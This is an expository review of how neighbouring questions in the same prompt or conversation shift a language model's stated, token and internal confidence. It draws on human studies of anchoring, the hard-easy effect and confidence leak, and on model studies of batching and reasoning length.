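# How other questions in the same prompt change a language model's confidence in each answer

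## What is a model's confidence, and when do other questions distort it?

A language model's confidence in an answer is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The model may write out the estimate itself, or a researcher may read it from the model's inner workings. People use these estimates to decide which answers to trust and which to check. Most research on them poses one question at a time, but in practice a model often handles many questions together. Its confidence in one answer can then depend on the other questions' difficulty, their content, and the answers the model has already given.

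The *target item* is the question or claim under study. Its *neighbours* are the other questions or claims in the same context. A target item with no neighbours is *alone*.

### Why nothing keeps questions apart

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. Raschka, in *autoregressive text generation*, uses the prompt "Every effort moves you" as an example. If the program picks a comma, the next run starts from those four words plus the comma. Each new token therefore depends on both the prompt and the model's earlier output, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

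A language model receives a prompt of 25 numbered questions as one string, in which the numbers and blank lines are just more tokens. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains what this means for a *batch*, a set of items that share one prompt and get one response. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, the context already holds the texts of the other 24 and the eleven verdicts written so far, and either can influence the new verdict. A model may happen to show *separability*, meaning that an item's result depends on neither its neighbours nor its position, but nothing in the model's design enforces this.

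Users often want other questions in the prompt to influence the answer. In few-shot prompting, which Jurafsky and Martin also describe, the user places a few solved questions before the unsolved one, which improves the result without changing the model's weights. Even examples with wrong answers can help, apparently because they show the task and the format. An unrelated question can interfere with the answer through the same mechanism that lets a worked example improve it.

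### Four ways questions come to share a context

The simplest case is a single prompt with many questions. People usually combine questions to save money, since separate requests would each repeat the same instructions. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of annotation work in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80%.

Questions also accumulate over the turns of a conversation. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies the simplest case, with two different yes-or-no questions about the same thing (whether chess is a sport, then whether it is physically demanding). It compares pairs of conversations that differ only in the one-word answer to the first question. In a conversation, the model answers the first question before it sees the second, so earlier turns can affect later answers but not the reverse. When all the questions are in a single prompt, a question can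 also affect the answers to those listed before it.

A prompt can instead ask the model to rate a list of claims. One prompt in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) lists factual statements and asks for brief reasoning and a score from 0 to 100 for each. When the model scores the eighth statement, its context already contains its previous seven scores.

A single long answer can also contain many claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats such an answer as a set of small claims, each with its own confidence, that can be checked separately. One score for the whole answer would be hard to interpret because a long response can mix well-supported facts with outright errors, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out. The effect of the surrounding claims is hard to study in this case, partly because the model chooses them itself.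 To test a claim on its own, an experimenter must also take it out of its paragraph and ask about it separately, which may change its wording as well as remove the surrounding claims.

### Three kinds of confidence

*Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model gives to report how likely its answer is to be right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a ten-step scale of phrases from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Stated confidence is the only kind available for many products because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026).

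*Token confidence* is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. Kim and Kang compute it as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low just because it is long. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its token confidence is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false.

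Token confidence is very sensitive to the preceding text. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and measured its token confidence after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. A low value may reflect unexpected wording as much as a doubtful fact. So a difference in confidence between a batch and a single question might come entirely from the instructions around the items.

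*Internal confidence* is an estimate of correctness that a researcher reads from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple statistical model fitted to predict from those numbers whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built a probe for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that never mentioned confidence. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. The direction in the activations that carried this signal was almost perpendicular to the one that carried stated confidence.

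These kinds of confidence don't rise and fall together. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) measured them on the same conversations with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. As the user kept sending follow-ups, stated confidence fell, token confidence often rose, the probe's output rose on answers that stayed wrong, and P(True) mostly stayed the same. A finding about one kind of confidence is therefore at best a hint about the others. If a model's *answers* change when other questions are present, that is not, by itself, evidence about any kind of confidence.

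### How good is a confidence score?

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be right. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model can have either property without the other.

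To illustrate all the measures, suppose a model gives five answers with 0.9 confidence and five with 0.5 confidence, and three in each group are right.

- *Expected calibration error (ECE)* groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size. Here the gaps are 0.3 (0.9 against 0.6) and 0.1 (0.5 against 0.6), so ECE is 0.20. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the groups.
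- The *signed calibration gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy: 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10. It is smaller than the ECE because overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in the other partly cancel. A positive gap means overconfidence overall.
- The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 0.9 costs 0.81, a right one only 0.01, and anything at 0.5 costs 0.25. The ten answers average 0.29. Lower is better.
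- *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here it is exactly 0.5, no better than a coin, because both groups are equally accurate.

If the six right answers instead get a confidence of 0.99 and the four wrong ones get 0.95, AUROC becomes a perfect 1. But the model is now badly overconfident, because its confidence averages 0.974 and only 60% of its answers are right.

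Guessing at random on a four-choice question and always reporting 25% confidence earns an expected Brier score of 0.1875. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 private questions. The best two scored 0.103, while five did worse than the random-guessing baseline. Sensitivity also differs by kind of confidence. Across four models and two question sets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in phrases and 0.62 to 0.80 for rescaled token probabilities.

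### Shift and distortion

The *confidence shift* is the model's confidence in its answer to the target item when the prompt includes other questions, minus its confidence when the item appears alone. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) similarly defines a "belief shift" by comparing a model's responses to one question with and without accumulated context. Such a definition counts every change, including justified ones. If the other questions make the model answer correctly more often, its confidence should rise.

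The *distortion* takes that part out. It is the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy, averaged over items:

distortion = (confidence in company − confidence alone) − (accuracy in company − accuracy alone)

This is a working definition for the present purpose, not an established measure. It amounts to the change in the signed calibration gap.

For example, a model might have a mean confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75 on questions posed alone, but a mean confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.65 on the same questions in a batch. The shift in confidence is only +0.02, but accuracy falls by 0.10, so the distortion is +0.02 − (−0.10) = +0.12. The model's overconfidence rises from 5 to 17 percentage points, and looking at confidence alone would miss most of that increase.

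Distortion measures departure from the alone condition, which may itself be badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time in both conditions but reports 0.60 alone and 0.75 in a batch. Its distortion is +0.15, even though it is perfectly calibrated in the batch. Mean distortion can also hide changes in individual items. If the other questions raise confidence by 0.20 on half the items and lower it by 0.20 on the other half, with no change in accuracy, the mean is zero. Xie and Alanwar warn of this kind of cancellation in verdicts, where aggregate scores can stay nearly flat while individual items move both ways. Measuring distortion on one item takes repeated attempts, like the 50 per question that Miao and Ungar used, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Subtracting accuracy from confidence makes sense only if the confidence score can be read as a probability of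 being right, which raw token confidence need not be.

### Three reasons for a shift

*The neighbouring questions contain real information about the target question.* In a pub quiz, question 3 asks in which year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and question 9 asks who cut the ribbon at its opening in 1932. A contestant who notices this should be much more confident in her answer to question 3. Ignoring the clue would be a mistake, because her chance of being right rises along with her confidence.

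A rise in confidence caused by new information is hard to tell from one that any extra text would have caused. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for the difference in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*. Models guessed a secret city from accumulating clues, and in one condition the researchers replaced the latest clue with filler, such as an exchange confirming that the hint was valid. Averaged over four models, confidence measured by P(True) rose by 14.07 points after a genuine clue and by 5.64 after filler. Two of the models accounted for all of the rise after filler, so the effect is not universal, but for those two a good part of the apparent learning required no new information.

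*The neighbours make the answer itself worse or better.* A bookkeeper who adds up twenty columns in one sitting may slip more often than one who adds up a single column, or may hit her stride and slip less. If she makes more slips and says she is less sure of her totals, there is nothing wrong with her confidence. The damage is in the sums. Distortion appears when confidence fails to follow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, give an example from conversations in which the second turn tries to talk the model out of its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, many right answers turned wrong while token confidence stayed too high, and ECE went from 6.4% on the first turn to 26.4% on the second. (The pressure there came from a user's persuasion and not from another question.)

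Other questions in a prompt can change the confidence a model reports without changing its answer or reasoning. A student might mark an answer "probably right" on one day and "certain" on another, after five very easy questions, though her answer and reasons are the same. Something similar happens in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), where a model rated its confidence in identical stretches of partial reasoning. On average, its ratings were higher when other material surrounded the problem than when the problem appeared alone. Token confidence can be distorted in a similar way. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that handles both images and text answered 200 mathematics problems repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. After one round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, with no gain in accuracy.

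Only this last kind of shift is clearly an error. The same answer, reached for the same reasons, has one chance of being right, so two different reports of that chance cannot both be correct, though the shift does not show which is wrong. But neighbouring questions can be informative even when they don't mention the target's subject. For example, a run of trick questions is a good reason to suspect that the next may be a trick too. Drawing the neighbours at random from unrelated material removes most such clues, and grading the answers shows whether they got worse. The cleanest design fixes the answer in advance, as Kim and Kang did, so that only the confidence can change.

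## How does a list of questions change people's confidence?

Psychologists have studied for decades how one judgement affects the next. Their findings suggest what to look for in language models, which learn from human writing but may not share human biases. Rahnev points out in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* that many experiments have raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. It is less clear whether a neighbouring question raises or lowers confidence.

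A judgement shows *assimilation* if it moves towards the items or judgements before it, and *contrast* if it moves away from them. After a run of very easy questions, assimilation would make a person more confident about a question of medium difficulty, and contrast would make them less confident.

### Anchors, scales and streaks

Anchoring is the best-known kind of assimilation. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they just saw and adjust too little.

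A person's own unfinished work can also be an anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the numbers in descending order (8 × 7 × 6...) and 512 among those who saw them in ascending order (1 × 2 × 3...). The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the full product from that result.

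Neither experiment measured confidence, but a related one came closer. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group of people gave a low or high value that they thought the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond. A second group saw the median values and gave the odds that the truth did not lie beyond them. If both groups had judged alike, the second would have answered 9 to 1. Its median answer was 3 to 1, perhaps because people started from even odds and adjusted too little. If models anchor in the same way, a confidence score of 95 for the seventh claim in a list should raise the score for the eighth, even when the claims are unrelated.

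Ratings can also show contrast, which means that the same feeling of certainty gets a lower rating when the person feels surer of most of the other answers. Range-frequency theory, which Parducci proposed in 1965, treats a rating as a compromise between dividing the range of items seen into equal parts and using each rating about equally often. The theory is about rating things such as sizes or sounds, but one can apply it to confidence. Suppose a person feels certainty of strengths 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 about five answers. The 5 lies halfway along the range, so its range value is 0.5. It ranks above three of the other four, so its frequency value is 0.75. With equal weights, the rating is 0.625. If the strengths are instead 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9, the range value of the 5 is still 0.5, but it ranks above only one of the other four, so its frequency value falls to 0.25 and its rating to 0.375.

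Such a shift may change only how people use the scale, or it may also change the impression behind their answers. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments in which changing how often blue items appeared shifted the boundary of what people called blue. The researchers then asked only how similar the colours looked, without using category names. Perceived similarity also depended on whether 90% of the items came from one category or the two categories were equally common. Similarly, the other questions in a prompt may change only a model's stated confidence, or its internal confidence as well.

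Yes-or-no decisions can show contrast too. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that they tended to avoid deciding the same way twice in a row. The bias was stronger when successive cases were similar or close in time, and when the decision-makers had weaker incentives to be accurate. The researchers suggest that this happens because people expect even a short random sequence to look balanced. In their 2015 slides, an imagined series of 21 coin flips never has more than two heads or tails in a row, while a real series of the same length has a run of five heads and another of five tails.

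Chen and colleagues could not fully rule out another explanation, in which an average case looks weak because a strong one came just before it. With a model, an experimenter can test the two explanations by changing the earlier verdicts but not the earlier claims. The next verdict should change if the gambler's fallacy is the cause, but not if the cause is the contrast between the claims themselves. Either result would be about verdicts rather than confidence, and the officials' decisions don't show how confident they were either.

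### Easy questions first

Students think they did better on a test when the easy questions come first. Weinstein and Roediger (2012), in *The effect of question order on evaluations of test performance*, describe their earlier finding that people who took a general knowledge quiz in this order were more optimistic at the end, regardless of how well they had done. Jackson and Greene (2014), in *Impression formation of tests*, found the same in four experiments. The effect remained when everyone had the same time limit for each question, when people did not write down their answers, and when the questions were multiple-choice.

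Eyewitnesses show a similar bias. In a 2016 study, Michael and Garry showed people a simulated crime and then asked them questions about it, ordered from easiest to hardest or the reverse. According to *How do ordered questions bias eyewitnesses*, people who got the easy questions first gave higher estimates of how many they had got right and trusted their memory of the crime more.

One explanation is anchoring, in which the opening questions create an impression of the whole test and people adjust it too little as they go on. But in *Question order bias in retrospective evaluations of item and associative recognition*, the effect appeared when people had to recognise single items and reversed when they had to recognise associations between items. The thesis *The order of questions on a test affects how well students believe they performed* investigates another explanation, that people's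 memory of the individual questions is biased when they look back. This would not obviously apply to a model, because its context still contains every question when it makes its estimate.

In Weinstein and Roediger's original experiments, the order of the questions changed the estimates people made after each block of questions, but not their ratings of single answers. So a model might estimate a higher total score when the easy questions come first without being more confident in any one answer.

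Confidence in single answers can move in the opposite direction. The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes an experiment in which Pansky and Goldsmith gave people 30 general knowledge questions with four options each. Half the participants started with ten very hard questions and the others with ten very easy ones. The remaining 20 were of medium difficulty for everyone. Mean confidence on those 20 was 0.64 after the hard start and 0.52 after the easy start, but accuracy did not differ significantly (0.55 and 0.52).

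The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore 0.09 after the hard start and zero after the easy one. This difference shows a contrast effect, which Pansky and Goldsmith explain by how easily an answer comes to mind. After ten hard questions, a medium one feels easy. The easy start may also have distorted confidence, but the study can't rule this out because nobody answered the medium questions alone.

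The shift in confidence also seems to have changed how many answers people offered. Participants could withhold an answer or offer it for points, and a cash reward depended on offering more right answers than wrong ones. They offered more of their answers to the medium-difficulty questions after the hard start. Their estimated threshold for offering an answer was no lower, which suggests that their higher confidence caused the increase. A system that relays a model's answer whenever the model's stated confidence exceeds a fixed level could have the same problem.

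### Hard lists and easy lists

People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*. It appears with both general knowledge and simple visual comparisons. For example, a person's accuracy might fall from 85% on an easy list to 60% on a hard one, while her mean confidence falls only from 75% to 70%.

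Part of the effect can be a statistical artefact. If researchers classify a question as hard because few people in their experiment got it right, some of the "hard" questions will be of average difficulty and have low accuracy only by chance. People's confidence in their answers to those questions isn't lowered by the same chance, so overconfidence on the hard questions looks larger than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of answers to sort the questions and another to measure overconfidence. This is easy with a model, which can answer the same question many times.

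*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) instead explains overconfidence by how the experimenter chose the questions. Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger may use a cue, such as which one has a famous football club. If the cue is right for 80% of ordinary pairs of cities, she reports 80% confidence. She will be well calibrated on a random sample of cities. But quiz setters like questions with surprising answers, where such cues fail, so she will be overconfident on those.

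The theory also offers an explanation for the *confidence-frequency effect*, in which people's confidence in single answers doesn't match their estimate of how many they got right. Someone whose confidence averages 75% over 50 questions should expect about 37 right answers, but when asked afterwards how many she got right, she may say 30. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people rely on the cue when judging a single answer, and on how they usually do on such tests when judging the whole list. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer argued that the probability of a single case and a relative frequency are different things, and that some supposed errors of reasoning come from confusing them.

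Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random samples of questions were also easier than the selected ones. If so, the hard-easy effect, rather than fair sampling, might explain why the overconfidence disappeared. Later studies found overconfidence on hard random samples, but defenders of the theory attributed this to the hard-easy effect too. A fair test would need to compare random and selected questions of equal difficulty.

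The test-order experiments show that the estimate for the whole list can change with the order of the questions while performance stays the same, so it is not a neutral standard either. It would be worth asking a model for both its confidence in each answer and an estimate of how many it got right in the batch, since the other questions may affect the two differently. A model that is overconfident on a benchmark of unusually tricky questions may not be overconfident on ordinary ones.

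### Fixed and moving cut-offs

Another explanation of the hard-easy effect comes from signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a decision about noisy evidence. Suppose a person must say whether a faint pattern tilts left or right. Her evidence on each trial is a number, positive for right and negative for left, and numbers further from zero are stronger evidence. She reports high confidence when the evidence is stronger than a *cut-off*.

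The same strength of evidence implies a higher probability of being right in an easy task than in a hard one. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, give an example with a cut-off of 1. Right-tilted patterns produce evidence scattered in a bell curve around one average, and left-tilted patterns around another. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′, and a larger d′ makes the task easier. If both tilts are equally common, evidence of strength c gives odds of e^(d′c) to 1 that the answer is right. With c = 1, the probability of being right is 62% in a hard task (d′ = 0.5), 73% in a medium one (d′ = 1) and 88% in an easy one (d′ = 2). To correspond to 73% in every task, the cut-off would have to be 2 in the hard task, 1 in the medium one and 0.5 in the easy one.

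Psychologists disagree about how much people make this change. Ferrell and McGoey's 1980 model keeps the cut-offs fixed when difficulty changes. Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell argued in 1996 that people partly adjust them. Suppose the person uses only two ratings, 82% above the cut-off and 61% below it. These ratings are about right for the medium task when the cut-off is 1. The table gives her mean confidence on lists of each difficulty if she keeps that cut-off, moves it halfway to the ideal value, or moves it all the way.

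| List | Accuracy | Confidence, fixed cut-off | Confidence, cut-off moved halfway | Confidence, cut-off fully moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 60% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Medium | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Easy | 84% | 72% | 74% | 77% |

With a fixed cut-off, she is overconfident by 8 points on the hard list and underconfident by 12 on the easy one, so the hard-easy effect appears even though she judges single trials the same way. Moving the cut-off reduces both errors. Some underconfidence remains on the easy list because she cannot report more than 82%.

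The evidence from perception favours nearly fixed cut-offs. Xue and colleagues reanalysed data from 20 people who had each judged 2,800 tilted patterns at three levels of difficulty. They scored the change between the hard and easy conditions, with zero meaning no change. The strength of evidence at the cut-offs scored 0.09 on average, while the log odds at the cut-offs scored 0.44. The log odds should have stayed constant if people were reporting their chance of being right. The small change in the strength of evidence at the cut-offs might reflect partial adjustment, but occasional lapses or noise in the ratings could also produce it. The cut-offs were also fairly stable in two further experiments, one in which people were told how hard each trial was and one in which the difficulty stayed constant for 120 trials.

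Brown and Steyvers found more adjustment, but in people's cut-offs for the decision itself, not for confidence. When blocks of easy and difficult trials alternated, people took around 14 trials on average to adapt their cut-offs. A model that adapted as slowly would be more than halfway through a batch of 25 questions before its cut-offs suited the batch's difficulty.

### Confidence that leaks into the next judgement

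Confidence in one task can affect confidence in an unrelated one. Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues (2015), in *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making*, showed people 40 letters at a time for one second, a mix of red and blue Xs and Os. People said whether there were more Xs or more Os and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, then did the same for red and blue. A clear majority of Xs gave no information about the colours, but the two confidence ratings had an average correlation of 0.23 among the 26 people analysed.

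Accuracy on the colours was about the same whether the answer about the letters had been right or wrong. Changes in attention would have affected accuracy on both tasks, so they probably don't explain why confidence in the two was linked. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the colour task between runs of 100 trials. When it was easy, people were more confident about the letters, although they were no more accurate. In a separate experiment, people were more confident about medium-contrast patterns when the same block included high-contrast patterns than when it included low-contrast ones. Both results show assimilation, the opposite of what Pansky and Goldsmith found.

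Rahnev and colleagues tested whether people's confidence in one task correlates with their confidence in another simply because they tend to press the same key twice. They had 18 people report confidence in a different way for each task. For one, people moved a mouse along a line. For the other, they could either answer or take a smaller but guaranteed reward, and choosing to answer counted as high confidence. Confidence in the two tasks still had a correlation of 0.26. A similar control for models would be to request one confidence as a number and the next as a phrase, so that a model could not produce the effect by copying its last score.

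Bocheva, Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *Serial effects in choice and confidence modulate each other*, found that confidence leaked from one answer to the next in all 26 experiments they examined, which included 1,876 people. In the perception experiments, a confidence rating one point higher on one trial went with a rating 0.24 points higher on the next. In the memory experiments, which are closer to factual questions, the increase was only 0.10 points. It was 0.17 when people gave the same answer to two successive memory questions and about zero when they switched answers. When exact repeats of a rating were excluded, the memory experiments showed no tendency for people to choose a nearby rating next, so the leak between memory questions may be little more than people repeating the same rating. If models behave similarly, the leak should be larger between two claims judged true than between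 one judged true and one judged false.

Rahnev and colleagues explain the leak with moving cut-offs. Difficulty tends to persist in everyday life, since fog or a headache makes many tasks harder at once. Someone who was sure of her last judgement therefore expects stronger evidence for the next one and lowers her cut-off. In the best-fitting model of the letters experiment, people expected evidence about 1.31 times as strong after a rating one point above their average. To keep the cut-off at the same probability, they would have to divide it by 1.31, so a cut-off of 1 would fall to 0.76 and more answers would pass it. This adjustment makes sense when difficulty persists, but in these experiments it mostly didn't, so the adjustment only added error. The confidence ratings of people who showed more leak also separated their right and wrong answers less well.

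The explanation doesn't fit well with the results of Xue and colleagues, whose participants barely changed their cut-offs even when told how hard each trial was. The two findings would be compatible if people respond to how sure they felt a moment ago rather than to what they are told about difficulty, but this is a guess.

### Where the predictions for models conflict

In the cut-off example, the person gets a question of medium difficulty right 69% of the time. Suppose that question appears in a list of hard ones. If her cut-off stays at 1, her mean confidence in it remains 69%. If she raises the cut-off to 2 to suit the hard list, her confidence falls to 63%, which is assimilation. If the question feels easy by comparison and she lowers the cut-off to 0.5, her confidence rises to 75%, which is contrast. Her accuracy is the same in every case, so both changes distort her confidence. In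 a list of easy questions, assimilation would raise her confidence and contrast would lower it.

All three possibilities have some human evidence. The results of Xue and colleagues fit the fixed cut-off, the leak experiments fit assimilation, and Pansky and Goldsmith's quiz fits contrast. The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement, since the quiz tested knowledge and the clearest evidence for assimilation comes from perception tasks. The quiz is the closer comparison for factual questions given to a model, but it used only one design, with all the hard questions first.

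Moving cut-offs improve calibration when every question in a list is about equally hard, but they distort confidence in a question that is unlike its neighbours. A model that adapted to each batch could therefore be badly calibrated on mixed batches even if it looked well calibrated on uniform ones.

How far back an earlier question appeared may also matter. When people identify tones by loudness or lines by length, their responses shift towards the previous item and away from earlier ones. If a model's confidence followed this pattern, an easy question immediately before the target would raise the model's confidence in its answer to the target, while easy questions further back would lower it. Shuffling the batches and averaging the results could then hide both effects, so an experiment on models should record which question came immediately before the target as well as which others were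 in the batch.

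## Do models answer less accurately when questions share a prompt?

Models often answer less accurately when questions share a prompt, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model's confidence should fall by the same amount.

The useful measure is accuracy per question. A model that gets each of ten questions right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, even if the questions don't affect each other.

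### Batching to save money

Batching began as a way to avoid resending the same worked examples with every question. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, put 12 worked examples in each prompt. Adding one new question makes 13 questions in the prompt for one answer. Adding six makes 18 for six answers, which reduces the input per answer from 13 questions to three.

Batching questions in one prompt seemed to change accuracy only slightly. On ten datasets, OpenAI's Codex model scored between 3 points higher and 4 points lower in batches than on single questions. These figures slightly overstate accuracy in batches because they use the best batch size for each dataset. Accuracy usually fell as batches grew, often sharply at six questions, so Cheng and colleagues recommended fewer than six. The largest loss was on the dataset where Codex was least accurate to begin with. On questions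 about tables, batching also reduced accuracy more when the prompt included more of each table.

Worked examples show a model how to answer a batch, so accuracy might fall further without them. *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2024) tested seven models without examples on six classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Average accuracy was 75.5% when each text had its own prompt and 72.3% in batches of 3 to 100, and no position in the batch was clearly worse than the others. The form of the request mattered much more. Accuracy was 32 points lower when the models had to list which texts belonged to a category, one category at a time, than when they labelled the texts in turn.

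Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B up to ten reasoning problems at once. The models did about as well as on single problems when all the problems came from one dataset. When each came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below the level predicted from single-problem results in 81.7% of comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points. Unrelated questions suit research on confidence best because they give few clues about the target question, but they may also reduce accuracy the most.

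### Several hard problems at once

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can become much less accurate on hard batches. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks, with each question appearing once in every position in the batch. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models when questions were asked alone and in the largest batch. The last two are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

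| Model | 12 school word problems (GSM8K) | 9 competition problems (MATH-500) | 5 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5 hard competition problems (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2% → 95.8% | 97.0% → 88.8% | 70.2% → 60.7% | 81.7% → 31.3% |
| o4-mini | 93.7% → 93.1% | 90.0% → 81.0% | 76.3% → 72.8% | 73.3% → 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.5% → 95.4% | 94.6% → 85.0% | 60.1% → 50.7% | 72.9% → 41.9% |
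| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.5% → 87.8% | 93.0% → 49.4% | 51.0% → 27.2% | 54.2% → 5.8% |

Putting twelve easy problems in one prompt barely lowers accuracy, but putting five hard ones together lowers DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 50 points. The two smaller models are less than 2 points apart on single MATH-500 problems but more than 35 points apart when nine share a prompt, so accuracy on single problems is a poor guide to accuracy on several. With five science questions in a prompt, the smallest model does barely better than guessing among four options.

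Some of the lost accuracy comes from missing answers. On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1's most common failures were mistakes in reasoning and skipped questions, often because it concentrated on the first problem. A smaller model, Light-R1-7B, more often repeated itself endlessly or reached the output limit. Raising that limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference to the two models that Pan and colleagues retested, so lack of space was not the main cause in general.

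Skipped questions complicate any comparison of confidence, because the model states no confidence for them. Leaving them out limits the batch result to the questions the model answered, while counting them as wrong lowers accuracy without providing confidence scores to compare with it. It would be better to report them separately.

Accuracy was also higher for questions early in the prompt, and batches that ran from easy to hard did better than those that ran from hard to easy. Pan and colleagues suggest that a hard opening question leads to long, repetitive reasoning that interferes with the later questions. Students who see easy questions first think they did better even when they didn't. A model that sees easy questions first might actually do better, so any increase in its confidence could be justified.

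### Less reasoning and fewer checks

*Reasoning Shift* compares four ways of posing the same problem: alone, with a second problem, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, and as the second turn of a conversation whose first turn was an unrelated problem. The main test used 400 olympiad mathematics problems. Posed alone, each problem took an average of about 9,000 to 30,000 reasoning tokens, depending on the model. The table gives accuracy, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

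| Model | Alone | With a second problem | After Shakespeare | As a second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 62.4% (−30%) | 67.8% (−43%) | 67.0% (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 52.8% (−39%) | 67.0% (−32%) | 71.0% (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% (−28%) | 64.0% (−51%) | 69.3% (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 67.0% (−41%) | 80.3% (−14%) | 82.5% (−6%) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 65.0% (−34%) | 70.8% (−21%) | 72.8% (+3%) |

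Adding a second problem to the prompt lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no other condition lowered it more for any of the five models. Reasoning became shorter in all but one case.

On MATH-500, about nine tenths of the reduction in Qwen3-32B's reasoning came after its first candidate answer, where a model normally checks its work. The model used an average of 3,421 reasoning tokens when given a problem alone and 2,375 when irrelevant text came first. Its first candidate answer appeared only 99 tokens sooner, after 698 tokens instead of 797.

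To test whether the reasoning was shorter only because it contained less to check, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones. It finished its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the continuations without the irrelevant text and 5% of those with it. The earlier reasoning was identical in both cases, so the extra text must have made the model stop sooner. The same kind of text also raised the model's stated confidence in partial reasoning.

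Extra checking recovered some of the lost accuracy. When the researchers appended to Gemma's reasoning an instruction to check everything again, its accuracy on problems placed after Shakespeare's plays rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed the plays from the prompt, it rose to 71.8%, almost as high as for problems posed alone.

Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the lower accuracy on pairs, however. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned for longer per problem in a pair than after Shakespeare, yet it was less accurate. It did worse on the second problem of a pair (58.0%) than on the first (66.8%), while gpt-oss-120b did about equally well on both. On programming tasks, gpt-oss-120b did much worse on the first task of a pair (51%) than on the second (86%) or on a task alone (89%). Accuracy may have fallen so much on only one of the two tasks because some programs were missing from the final response,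 but *Reasoning Shift* does not identify the cause.

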